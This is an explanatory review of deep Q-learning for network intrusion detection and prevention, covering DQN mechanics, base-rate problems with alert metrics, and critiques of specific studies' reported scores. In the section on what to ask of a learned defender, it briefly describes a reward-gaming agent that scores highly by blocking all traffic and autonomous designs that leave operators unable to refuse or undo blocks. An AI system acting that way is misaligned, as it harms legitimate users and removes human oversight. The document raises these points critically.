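# Deep Q-learning for intrusion detection and prevention: what it achieves and where it falls short

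## How intrusion detection works and what deep Q-learning adds

Intrusion detection means monitoring computers and networks for signs of attack. In deep Q-learning, a neural network learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each available action. Researchers have been combining the two since about 2019. Some studies use deep Q-learning only to label network traffic as benign or hostile, while others use it to decide how to respond to an attack, such as by restarting a service or restoring a machine from a clean copy.

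The first reason to automate intrusion detection is that even a small network produces more audit records than people can read. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It would produce about a million audit records a day, of which perhaps twenty would relate to an intrusion. Hand-written rules can check the records, but attackers change their methods, and people then have to rewrite the rules. A learner that improves from feedback might keep up with less of that work, which is much of the appeal of deep Q-learning.

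### Detection, prevention and response

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors network traffic or machines and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. An intrusion prevention system (IPS) does the same and can also try to stop the attack. Administrators can usually turn off an IPS's prevention features and run it as an IDS, according to the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which Scarfone and Mell (2007) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide is old, but NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it and, as of July 2022, had announced no replacement.

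An IPS can intervene by cutting the connection, blocking the offending address or account, closing the targeted service to everyone, or reconfiguring a firewall. Some products can also clean the traffic, for example by removing an infected attachment and delivering the rest of the email.

An intrusion response system (IRS) chooses among countermeasures after an attack is detected. *Deep Q-Learning based Reinforcement Learning Approach for Network Intrusion Detection* (Alavizadeh, Jang-Jaccard and Alavizadeh, 2021) describes earlier work that weighed the cost of carrying out a response, the resources available and the time involved.

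A wrong block usually does more harm than a wrong alert, which takes up some of an analyst's time but lets the traffic through. The block cuts off a legitimate user before anyone has looked at the evidence, and blocking a whole service affects its legitimate users in roughly the same way as a denial-of-service attack. Some IPS sensors therefore have a simulation mode that suppresses all preventive actions and only reports when one would have occurred. Scarfone and Mell advise organisations to begin with a few sensors and prevention switched off.

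Inaction is still risky because a missed attack can cost more than either kind of false alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring them makes the IDS useless. It proposes waiting before responding, which gives a real attacker more time.

### Signatures and anomalies

Signature-based detection compares traffic with a list of patterns of known threats. A signature might be an email attachment named "freepics.exe", a name that known malware uses. The method is simple and works very well on threats already in the list, but it fails on new ones and on many small variations. For example, an attacker can get past that signature by renaming the file "freepics2.exe".

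Anomaly-based detection compares current activity with a profile of normal activity. The system might learn over days or weeks that web browsing takes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, and then raise an alert when the share climbs well above that. This method can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but it also raises false alarms because plenty of unusual activity is innocent. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a monthly maintenance job that moves large files. If the job did not run during the training period, it will look like an attack when it does. Profiles also become outdated as networks change. A system can avoid this by continually updating its profile, but an attacker can then increase malicious activity so slowly that it becomes part of the profile.

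Researchers generally classify learned detectors as anomaly detectors. *A Survey for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Yang, Acuto and colleagues, 2024) does so, and describes a pipeline that collects traffic, extracts features, runs a neural network and raises an alert. This classification is a little generous, because a network trained on labelled examples of past attacks learns from known threats, much as a person writing a signature does. The network may generalise better than a signature that matches a filename, but only a test on unfamiliar attacks can establish that.

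### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

Reinforcement learning treats a problem as a sequence of choices. The learner, or agent, observes a state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. For a network defender, the state might be sensor readings, the actions might include blocking an address or doing nothing, and the reward might be one point for every minute the web server stays available.

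The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, write as a tuple (S, A, R, P, γ). S, A and R are sets of states, actions and rewards. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

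"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on earlier history. Whether this holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. For example, an agent that sees one record at a time cannot tell whether a failed login is the first that day or the five-hundredth. Designers can partly fix this by including recent history in the state, but not completely, because a defender never sees everything an intruder is doing.

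The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. An agent that knew every Q-value would have a simple policy (the rule by which it picks actions): always take the action with the highest one. Q-learning starts with arbitrary guesses at these values and corrects them from experience. After each step it applies the update

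Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it reached, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in that state. The target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), is a new estimate of the action's value, and the bracketed term is the difference between the target and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the update moves the old estimate toward the target.

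Suppose a defender has blocked a suspicious address. Its estimate for that action was Q = 2, the reward is r = 1, and the best Q-value in the next state is 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 above the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the update adds a tenth of that difference, so the new Q is 2 + 0.35 = 2.35. If the same thing happened again and the best Q-value in the next state were still 5, the estimate would rise to 2.665.

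Most of the target in this example comes from the 5, which is itself an estimate. Building estimates from other estimates is called bootstrapping, and because Q-learning does this, an error in one state's value spreads to the states that lead to it.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, which needs the right answer for every training example, a Q-learner needs only a score for what it did, and the score may come late. For example, an agent that isolates a machine might not find out for many steps whether it stopped the infection from spreading. Q-learning also doesn't require anyone to specify P in advance, which matters because nobody can write down the probabilities of what an attacker will do next.

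These advantages matter much less when the agent trains on a fixed file of labelled traffic. Alavizadeh and colleagues, who use such a file, acknowledge that their agent performs "no real action" on its environment. The agent labels a record, the program checks that label against the correct one, and the next record comes up regardless of the agent's choice. This is close to supervised classification. The sequential part of the theory matters much more when the agent can change the network it is defending.

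### From a table to a deep Q-network

Basic Q-learning stores its values in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. For network traffic, the table would be far too large. NSL-KDD, a labelled set of connection records that many researchers use to test detectors, describes each record by 41 features. Even if every feature could take only two values, there would be about 2.2 trillion possible states, and many features take far more than two. A table also gives the agent no way to apply what it learned in one state to similar states it hasn't visited.

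Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network. Their deep Q-network (DQN) takes a state as input and outputs one Q-value for each action, so a single pass through the network is enough to compare all the options. They trained it on the screen images of seven Atari video games, where it outperformed earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. The version now in general use trains in a loop:

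1. The network computes a Q-value for each action in the current state.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that with probability ε it takes a random one.
3. The agent stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory.
4. The program draws a random batch from the memory, computes a target for each item, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its Q-values and the targets.
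5. At regular intervals the program copies the weights into a second network, the target network, which supplies the next-state values for step 4.

The random choices in step 2 are called epsilon-greedy exploration. Without them, an agent could settle on the first action that looked good and never learn whether others were better. Mnih and colleagues started with ε = 1, so that every move was random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames. Random moves are harmless in a video game, but on a working network one might disconnect the payroll server, which is a strong reason to train defensive agents on recorded traffic or in a simulated network (a cyber gym) before deploying them on a real one.

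Experience replay stores the agent's experiences and trains the network on random samples of them. The network can then learn from each experience many times. Random sampling also breaks up the similarity between consecutive experiences, which would otherwise make learning inefficient. Another problem is that the agent's current policy determines what data it collects. In a video game, for example, an agent that mostly moves left collects data mostly from the left side of the screen, and it may get stuck there or its value estimates may diverge. Including older experiences in the training samples reduces this feedback.

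Mnih and colleagues drew uniformly from the replay memory and overwrote the oldest items, and they recognised that this gives important experiences no special weight. This is a weakness for security because attacks are often rare. If a memory of a million traffic records held 100 attacks, only about one in 313 random batches of 32 (the size they used) would include an attack.

The target network is a temporarily frozen copy of the Q-network that keeps the training targets stable. These targets are calculated from Q-values (bootstrapping), so if one network supplied both the estimates and the targets, every update would also shift the targets.

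DQNs still tend to overestimate the value of their actions. Every Q-value contains some error, and taking the maximum favours actions whose errors are high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) analyses a case in which all m actions are equally good and the errors are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. On average, the maximum then exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. Overestimating every value equally would be harmless because the ranking of actions would stay the same, but in practice the excess varies across states and actions, which can lead the agent to prefer a worse action.

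Double DQN uses the main network to select the best next action but takes that action's value from the target network. An action that only the main network overestimates therefore inflates the target less. Some overestimation remains because the target network is an older copy of the main one and shares many of its errors. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two Q-functions, each estimating the value of actions selected by the other. Their method outperformed double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

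Other methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their Q-values. In network defence, the one most often compared with DQNs is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is designed to keep training stable by preventing overly large updates.

### Measuring a detector when attacks are rare

Every detector, learned or not, produces four kinds of result. A true positive (TP) is an attack it flags, and a false negative (FN) is an attack it misses. A false positive (FP) is benign traffic it flags, and a true negative (TN) is benign traffic it leaves alone. The standard measures are ratios based on the number of results of each kind.

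A hypothetical detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign flows, where a flow is a stream of traffic between two machines. In a million flows, of which 100 are attacks, it would catch 99 attacks and raise 9,999 false alerts (1% of the 999,900 benign flows).

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all flows | Share of all flows labelled correctly | 99% |
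| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alerts that are real attacks | 0.98% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of real attacks caught | 99% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.019 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of benign flows flagged | 1% |

An analyst working through the 10,098 alerts would find one real attack in every 102. Accuracy does not reflect this problem, since a program that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate, which is higher than the detector. If each alert triggered an automatic block, the system would stop 99 attacks but also cut off 9,999 legitimate flows.

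Axelsson showed that the share of alarms that are genuine depends mainly on the false positive rate. In the small installation with twenty intrusive records in a million, perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 benign records would make about two-thirds of alarms genuine. If detection fell to 70%, that share would drop only to 58%. With perfect detection but one false alarm per 1,000 benign records, it would fall to around 2%. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms, including the true ones. Axelsson admitted that the number of intrusions was an assumption. More frequent attacks would raise the genuine share somewhat, but they would have to increase enormously to change the conclusion.

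Papers on learned detectors have since reported much lower false positive rates than the 1% in the example. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection System* (Tellache, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.16% on a dataset of recorded traffic, using a modified DQN that gives extra weight to rare attack types. At that rate, the million flows above would still produce about 1,600 false alerts for 100 attacks.

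A test set with a high share of attacks can hide this problem. According to counts from Yang and colleagues, about 57% of the records in the NSL-KDD test set are attacks. The same detector, with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, would have a precision of 99.2% there, compared with just under 1% in the million flows. In contrast, attacks make up roughly 0.025% of the entries in CMU-CERT, a synthetic dataset about malicious insiders. A precision or F1 score therefore means little without the share of attacks in the data.

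### What to ask of a learned defender

Scores like these measure how often an agent is right. Judging whether it should run on a network that people depend on also requires knowing what actions it can take, what its reward is based on, whether anyone can see why it acted, and whether anyone can stop it.

An agent that can shut down a service can do direct damage when it errs, whereas an agent with the same error rate that can only attach labels does none unless another system acts on those labels automatically.

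The choice of reward matters because training pushes the agent to maximise its reward and gives no weight to anything else. If designers reward a defender for stopping attacks but don't penalise it for turning away customers, it can score highly by blocking all traffic. The reward can also fail to reflect how serious an outcome is. Mnih and colleagues turned every positive game reward into 1 and every negative one into −1 to make training easier, and they noted that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small. In network defence, the same shortcut would penalise a dropped connection as much as a hospital losing access to its records.

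Even before deep learning, analysts using anomaly-based products often struggled to work out why an alert occurred and whether it was valid, as Scarfone and Mell observed. A DQN gives them a score for each action. If isolating a machine scores 7.2 and leaving it alone scores 6.9, the agent isolates it, but the scores don't show which evidence made the difference.

Radack (2007), in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, notes that administrators of conventional products can usually turn prevention on or off separately for each type of alert. Researchers working on learning agents have often aimed for less human control. Alavizadeh and colleagues, for example, describe a high demand for autonomous systems that need "as little human intervention as possible". A designer with that goal has no particular reason to let an operator refuse or undo a block.

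## Two detectors trained on labelled traffic records

A reinforcement learner needs an environment that responds to its actions, but few organisations would let an untrained agent experiment on a working network. It also needs a reward, which is hard to provide in intrusion detection because live traffic doesn't come with labels showing which connections are attacks. People usually label the connections afterwards and store them in a dataset.

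*Application of deep reinforcement learning to intrusion detection for supervised problems* (Lopez-Martin, Carro and Sanchez-Esguevillas, 2020) trains its detector on labelled traffic records in place of the network. Alavizadeh and colleagues built a similar detector in 2021. Both detectors work as classifiers, but they gain little from the features that distinguish Q-learning from ordinary classification. The second study also reports some scores that its own data contradict.

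### Replacing the network with a file

Lopez-Martin and colleagues treat the features of a traffic record as the state and the possible labels as the actions. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. For each training batch, a sampling function shuffles the dataset, picks a random starting point and takes consecutive records from there. Each record serves as the "next state" of the one before it, although the two are unrelated.

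Training otherwise follows the usual DQN loop, with a small three-layer network that takes a record and outputs a Q-value for each label. The researchers also tried rewards based on how far a prediction was from the correct label, but the plain reward of 1 or 0 worked better.

They trained a DQN, a double DQN and two methods that learn a policy directly, policy gradient and actor-critic. As they describe it, their double DQN differs from their DQN only in having a second, delayed network to supply next-state values, which most DQNs now have. Policy gradient outputs a probability for each label and raises the probability of choices that brought above-average rewards. It needs whole sequences of decisions, so the researchers joined random records into sequences. Actor-critic pairs a network that chooses labels with one that predicts the reward, and learns from the gap between the predicted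 and actual rewards.

### Results on NSL-KDD and AWID

The researchers chose two datasets that are difficult in different ways. NSL-KDD is a revised version of a dataset from 1999. The Aegean Wi-Fi Intrusion Dataset (AWID) contains wireless traffic with three types of attack: flooding a network with messages, injecting forged ones, and impersonating a legitimate device.

| | NSL-KDD | AWID |
|---|---|---|
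| Year of release | 2009 | 2016 |
| Training records | 125,973 | 1,795,574 |
| Test records | 22,544 | 575,642 |
| Labels the agent chose between | Normal, anomaly | Normal, flooding, injection, impersonation |
| Main difficulty | Up to 16.6% of test records are of types absent from training | 91% of records are normal |

On NSL-KDD, double DQN and DQN had the best accuracy, recall and F1, ahead of a support vector machine (a conventional classifier) and actor-critic. Double DQN's lead over DQN probably means little, because its second network only supplies the value of the next record, and both methods worked best when that value had almost no weight.

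The researchers used the full official NSL-KDD test set, which many others had not done. One earlier neural network that they cite was 99.3% accurate on the training data and 81.2% accurate on the test data. A study that tests on held-back training records can therefore report much higher accuracy than one that uses the official test set.

On AWID, random forest and a decision tree did best, with double DQN not far behind. But double DQN caught no impersonation attacks and labelled almost all of them as normal. Impersonation makes up only about 2.7% of AWID, so a detector can miss all of it and still be about 97% accurate.

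Lopez-Martin and colleagues acknowledged the poor result on impersonation but praised the model's recall on AWID as evidence that it misses few attacks. That recall is an average over all four classes, weighted by the number of records in each. The class sizes cancel out, so the figure equals accuracy, the share of all records labelled correctly. Since 91% of the records are normal, it mostly reflects how well the model recognises normal traffic.

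### Speed, flexible rewards and easy updating

Lopez-Martin and colleagues claimed several advantages for their approach besides its scores, including speed. On NSL-KDD, all four methods made predictions much faster than the support vector machine, and all but actor-critic also trained faster. They suggested that this speed would suit busy networks, such as those connecting household and industrial devices.

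The speed comes from the small network, though, and an ordinary classifier with the same network would be just as fast. The conventional neural network in the comparison was large, with hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 128 units, so the timings don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Another claimed advantage is that the reward need not be differentiable. Ordinary training requires an error measure whose slope the program can calculate, because it uses the slope to decide which way to adjust each weight. A reward can be any number, such as the estimated cost in dollars of missing a particular attack. This is an advantage in principle, but the reward that worked best was 1 or 0, which a classifier can handle easily. A classifier can also handle unequal costs by counting some training records more heavily.

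They also argued that the model is easy to update as new data arrives. Their experiments didn't test this, and other neural networks can continue training on new records too. Both need somebody to label the new records first. An agent on a live network would receive no reward until an analyst had worked out which connections were attacks, the same problem that led the researchers to use datasets.

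### A detector for types of attack

Alavizadeh and colleagues used only NSL-KDD, but they asked their agent to identify the type of attack as well. Their network has 41 inputs (one for each feature), two hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs. One output is for normal traffic and the others are for four types of attack:

- Denial of service (DoS) overwhelms a service so that others can't use it.
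- Probing scans a network for weaknesses.
- Remote to local (R2L) is an attempt by an outsider to gain local access.
- User to root (U2R) is an attempt by someone with local access to gain an administrator's powers.

The agent labels records in batches of 500. An episode has 100 batches, and the main results come from 200 episodes of training. At first the agent chooses labels at random 90% of the time, and this share shrinks by 1% at each step. Accuracy was highest after 250 episodes, which took about 17 minutes, and it fell when training continued to 300.

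The researchers trained the agent at four values of the discount factor γ (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9) and gave scores for three of them:

| γ | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.7807 | 0.7784 | 0.7676 | 0.8141 |
| 0.1 | 0.7473 | 0.6812 | 0.7466 | 0.7063 |
| 0.9 | 0.7578 | 0.6731 | 0.7580 | 0.6911 |

They concluded that the lowest value was best, which agrees with what Lopez-Martin and colleagues found. The evidence is fairly thin, because the table gives one figure for each setting and no measure of how much results vary between training runs. Accuracy was also about one point higher at 0.9 than at 0.1, the opposite of what we would expect if lower values were always better. Chance may therefore account for some of the 2.3-point difference between 0.001 and 0.9.

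An accuracy of 78% was not especially good for this dataset. Alavizadeh and colleagues' own comparison includes a hybrid neural network at 83% and another network at 79%, although they describe their model as more accurate than the alternatives. Their model trained faster, in 21 minutes compared with 72 for the hybrid, but the times come from separate studies and may reflect different computers. Lopez-Martin and colleagues also cite a 2017 model that reached 80% on the full test set with the same number of classes.

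### Why the discount factor has to be close to zero

In both studies, the next record is a random draw from a file, whatever label the agent chose, so the agent has nothing to plan.

The mathematics makes the consequence clear. With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected immediate reward for choosing label a on a record with features s is the probability p(a|s) that the label is correct. The correct Q-value is then

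Q(s,a) = p(a|s) + γC

where C is the average, over all records, of the highest Q-value. C doesn't depend on the current record or on the agent's choice. If the agent's best guess is right with average probability m, then C = m + γC, which gives C = m/(1 − γ).

Suppose m is 0.8. At γ = 0.9, C is 8, so every Q-value contains a constant of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. At γ = 0.001, the constant is about 0.0008.

Adding the same constant to every label's value leaves their ranking unchanged, so an agent with perfect Q-values would choose the same labels at any γ below 1. In training, however, the agent learns the values from individual targets, each of which includes the estimated value of one random record. At γ = 0.9, the difference between a right and a wrong label is 1, while the irrelevant part of the target is around 7 and varies from record to record. That part is also the network's own estimate, so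 its errors feed into later targets. At γ = 0.001, every target is within about 0.001 of either 0 or 1, so this problem practically disappears.

The network then only learns how likely each label is to be correct by minimising squared error, which is a standard way to train a classifier. Lopez-Martin and colleagues themselves described their method as "a classifier disguised as a DRL [deep reinforcement learning] algorithm".

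Treating classification as reinforcement learning also limits the feedback, because a Q-learner receives a reward only for the label it chooses. If it labels an R2L attack as a probe, the reward shows that "probe" was wrong but not that "R2L" was right. Random exploration helps it find the right label eventually, but that label is already in the file, so the program could have calculated the reward for all five labels at once.

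*Network Intrusion Detection Based on Extended RBF Neural Network* (Lopez-Martin, Sanchez-Esguevillas and colleagues, 2021) described a later detector as offline reinforcement learning, which usually means learning from stored experience without further interaction. That experience normally includes what happened after each action. Labelled traffic records contain no actions, so an agent can't learn about consequences from them.

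### Checking the reported scores

Some of the scores that Alavizadeh and colleagues report can't be right as they stand. The first is the overall F1 of 0.8141 at γ = 0.001. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can't be higher than their ordinary mean, which is 0.773 here. This limit applies to each class, and also to averages over classes if all three measures use the same weights. The researchers therefore either averaged F1 differently or made an error. The scores at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 are within this limit.

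The results for R2L attacks have a more serious problem. At γ = 0.9, the confusion matrix (a table of true labels against predicted ones) shows the detector identified none of the 2,754 R2L attacks in the test set and labelled 1,901 of them as normal. At γ = 0.001, the matrix in the journal version shows it identified about 220, or 8%. Yet the table of results by class gives R2L a recall of 0.8848 at that setting, or about 88%.

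The figure in the table probably measures something else. The table also gives 0.8848 as the accuracy for R2L, meaning the share of all records that the detector correctly sorted into "R2L" or "not R2L". A detector that never reported an R2L attack would score 0.878 on this measure, almost as high, because 19,790 of the 22,544 test records are not R2L.

The detector probably caught 158 of the 2,754 R2L attacks and raised one false R2L alarm. If the researchers averaged each score over "R2L" and "not R2L", weighted by the number of records, those counts would give an accuracy and recall of 0.8848, a precision of 0.8974 and an F1 of 0.8370, which match all four reported figures to the last digit. The real recall would then be about 6%, fairly close to the 8% in the confusion matrix.

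These figures affect the comparison with other detectors, where Alavizadeh and colleagues conclude that their model does better on every type of attack. For probes and R2L, the numbers they list as F1 are the accuracy figures from their table of results by class. The table below compares their figures with F1 scores calculated from the confusion matrix in the journal version.

| Class | Listed as F1 | F1 from the confusion matrix | Best F1 among the rivals |
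|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| DoS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Probe | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| R2L | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

The detector keeps a small lead on probes but loses its lead on DoS, and it falls well behind the best rival on R2L. The study's text says R2L results are very low because the class has few examples, which fits the confusion matrix but contradicts the table of results by class. U2R, the rarest type, has its own output in the network but doesn't appear in the matrix or the table.

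The journal version of Alavizadeh and colleagues' paper, published in March 2022, repeats both the impossible F1 and the R2L numbers. The journal also published the two referee reports, and neither referee questioned the scores. One asked for sharper figures. The other suggested a simpler structure and a flowchart, and asked whether so many citations of one author's work were necessary. The journal accepted the paper less than four weeks after submission.

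### Contextual bandits and the case for keeping Q-learning

If each record is a separate problem, a simpler model, the contextual bandit, fits better. The agent observes a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. There is no next state, so there is no discount factor to set. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies in *SoK*, including the one by Lopez-Martin and colleagues. They recommend contextual bandits for detectors that classify independent samples, and warn that chaining such samples together can teach an agent to rely on nonexistent patterns between records.

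This objection matters little in practice for a detector with γ at 0.001, which is already almost a bandit. It matters more when a designer leaves γ at 0.9 or higher, as is common in reinforcement learning. It also weakens claims that a detector gains from sequential decision-making when its training data has no meaningful sequence.

Many of the same researchers had already compared the two approaches on Android malware. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that treated each app as a separate one-step problem and compared it with a version in which each app led to the next. The one-step version did better in 74 of 100 settings, and the mean gain was 2.31 points on a 100-point scale. The measure was essentially the F1 score averaged over successive test periods.

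The comparison favours the one-step approach, but it doesn't isolate the effect of chaining, because the two versions also used different rewards. When the detectors neither retrained on new apps nor set uncertain ones aside, the chained version did better in three of four cases. The agents also used PPO instead of Q-learning, so the size of the effect on a DQN could differ.

McFadden and colleagues adapted PPO to one-step problems instead of using an existing deep contextual bandit algorithm. Those algorithms assume that the noise in the rewards follows a stable pattern, an assumption that fails when malware changes. They also learn from their complete history, whereas the researchers wanted to retrain on a selection of new samples. Their adaptation shows that a designer can drop the false sequence and still use reinforcement learning.

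The best argument for full Q-learning is that some detection problems are sequential. Suppose a detector can start with a few measurements that need few resources and then choose to take more, for example by spending computing time on a closer inspection of a connection. Each extra measurement reveals new information, so the next state depends on the action. The agent has to decide whether another measurement is worth the resources, and a discount factor close to zero would make it ignore the later benefit. Badr (2022), in *Enabling intrusion detection systems with dueling double deep Q-learning*, built a detector that has to use resources to obtain features in this way. Badr cautioned that the study's two datasets were simulated and not realistic, so its results are weak evidence of how much such a detector would save on a working network.

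Another argument is that an agent can do more than attach a label. McFadden and colleagues gave theirs a "reject" action, which sends an app to a person for inspection. At first the agent never used this action, because the reward gave it no incentive to. They then rewarded it for rejecting apps it would have misclassified and penalised it more heavily for rejecting apps it would have got right. With this reward, the agent beat the best conventional detector in 11 of 12 settings, even though the conventional detectors could reject the same number of apps.

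Depending on the data and features, the agent referred between about 45 and 655 apps a month for human review. That is probably manageable, since the researchers cite an estimate that an average company can review 80 samples a day. However, a reject action needs only a one-step problem, so this result is stronger evidence for learning from rewards in general than for Q-learning.

Some of the agent's advantage may also have come from its unequal rewards. McFadden and colleagues added components one at a time and found that giving more weight to malware, about 10% of the apps, raised the score by 7 to 22 points. They also trained a version of their network as an ordinary classifier, but with a standard error measure that lacked this weighting. A weighted classifier would have been a fairer test of whether reinforcement learning itself helped.

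### Labels without actions

The agents in both traffic studies only label traffic, so an ethical constraint would have no actions to restrict. For example, a hospital might want to forbid a defender from disconnecting its patient records, but these agents can't disconnect anything. They also don't block traffic, so an operator has no decision to approve or reverse. Ethical constraints and operator approval would have to apply to whatever system acts on the labels.

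Wrong labels could still do harm through that system. According to the confusion matrix for γ = 0.001, Alavizadeh and colleagues' detector labelled about 4% of normal records as attacks. At that rate, the earlier example of a million flows with 100 attacks would produce about 40,000 false alerts, and a firewall that acted on them would block as many legitimate connections. A larger penalty for false alarms might reduce the number, but neither study tested a reward that treated false alarms and missed attacks differently.

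### How researchers test detectors now

Both studies are now dated. NSL-KDD represents the networks and attacks of the 1990s, and AWID was already several years old when Lopez-Martin and colleagues used it. Each study also trained its models once and tested them on a fixed set of records, so its results can't show how long a detector would remain useful as traffic changes.

More careful tests now keep the data in chronological order. McFadden and colleagues required every training sample to be older than every test sample, the samples in a test to come from the same period, and the share of malware to be realistic. They used two datasets, one with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and the other with 159,839 from 2021 to 2023. For each, they trained on the first year and tested on the later years. They also compared their agent with conventional classifiers under the same conditions, including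 the same limits on how many new samples people could label.

Many papers on traffic detectors from 2025 and 2026 don't meet this standard. They report accuracy on a fixed split of a single dataset, and some still use NSL-KDD. Its 41 features include how long a connection lasted but not when it took place, so researchers can't use the dataset to test a detector on later traffic. The closest substitute is to test on the attack types that appear in its test set but not in its training data.

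## Detectors that must cope with new attacks and changing traffic

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to detection often justify it by its adaptability. Luna, Niure Kandel and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling Deep Q-Learning for Intrusion Detection*, argue that learning from rewards suits networks where attack types keep changing. Their detector reached 99.68% accuracy, but they trained and evaluated it in the same environment, and it caught none of the 173 web attacks in the data. Maliha and Atiquzzaman (2025), in *Q-ID*, claim that their detector can adapt to unseen attacks, but it learns from a fixed set of labelled traffic, with a default discount factor of 0.

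Such claims are hard to assess because "adaptable" can mean at least three things:

- Generalisation: the detector recognises attacks that its training data lacked, with no further training.
- Cheap retraining: people can update the detector with less labelled data or computing time than training from scratch would take.
- Learning in service: the detector keeps improving from the results of its own decisions while it monitors a live network.

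A detector can have any of these without the others. Learning in service is the closest to the usual picture of reinforcement learning.

A zero-day attack normally means one that exploits a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Researchers who test detectors use the term more loosely, for any class of attack missing from the training data, even if the attack is many years old. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*.

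Concept drift is change over time in the data a model receives, which makes what it learned in training less accurate. New attacks, new services and new habits among legitimate users can all cause it. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways to cope with drift, including periodic retraining, incremental updates and regularly updated groups of classifiers, none of which requires reinforcement learning.

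### Training a detector to raise fewer alerts

Rushendra, Ramli and Purnamasari (2026), in *Stability-Aware Evaluation of a CNN–LSTM–DQN Intrusion Detection System*, tested a DQN detector on zero-day attacks and drift. They first trained an ordinary classifier combining a convolutional neural network (CNN), which finds patterns among a flow's features, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences. They then froze this classifier and attached a DQN, which takes the classifier's output as its state and chooses between two actions, "benign" and "attack".

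The data came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a simulated dataset. The test set had 186 attacks in about 2.7 million flows, or one in 14,500. This ratio is much more realistic than the one in NSL-KDD, and it makes false alarms the main difficulty.

The researchers therefore measured alerts per million flows (ARMF) and built the measure into the reward:

reward = classification reward − λ × ARMF / 1,000,000

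The reward has two terms. The first is positive for a correct label and negative for a false alarm or a missed attack. The second subtracts the share of flows in the current window that raised an alert, multiplied by a weight λ. If one flow in a thousand raised an alert, every reward in that window would fall by 0.001λ.

This penalty can make the agent raise fewer alerts in general, but the agent can't learn to raise fewer only when analysts are already busy, because the state doesn't include the number of alerts so far.

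The experiment had eleven stages. The first four tested supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, and the next three tested versions of the DQN. The first version, the "naive" DQN, had no stabilising methods. The second added experience replay and a target network. The third used prioritised replay, which draws an experience more often when the network's estimate for it was further off. With uniform sampling, only about one training batch in 11 would have contained an attack.

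| Model | Attacks caught, of 186 | Recall | ARMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 183 | 98.39% | 44,846 |
| LSTM | 76 | 40.86% | 158,150 |
| CNN and LSTM | 181 | 97.31% | 31,413 |
| CNN and LSTM, as used by the DQN | 183 | 98.39% | 32,858 |
| Naive DQN | 79 | 42.47% | 383 |
| DQN with replay and target network | 158 | 84.95% | 12,728 |
| DQN with prioritised replay | 170 | 91.40% | 1,031 |

The naive DQN had a recall of 42.47%, compared with 98.39% for the classifier it was built on and 91.40% for the DQN with prioritised replay. The results tables list the 42.47% under the naive DQN, although the abstract seems to attribute it to the improved method. The naive DQN missed 107 attacks but was still 99.96% accurate, because attacks were too rare to affect accuracy much.

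Prioritised replay gave a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. The final agent missed 13 more attacks than the classifier underneath it but raised about 85,800 fewer false alarms. About one in 16 of its alerts was real, compared with one in 484 for the classifier. That could make the system usable for analysts, who might otherwise ignore its alerts.

It is less clear that reinforcement learning explains the result. The researchers trained the supervised models with extra weight on attacks, which makes a classifier flag more traffic. Requiring a higher score before raising an alert would have reduced the false alarms but missed some attacks. The results tables give only one setting for each model, so they don't show which approach catches more attacks at the same alert rate.

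Some of the reported scores are also wrong. One table gives the CNN an F1 of 99.19%, but another table in the same study correctly reports about 0.3%. The CNN raised 120,772 false alarms, and an F1 of 99.19% would require almost none.

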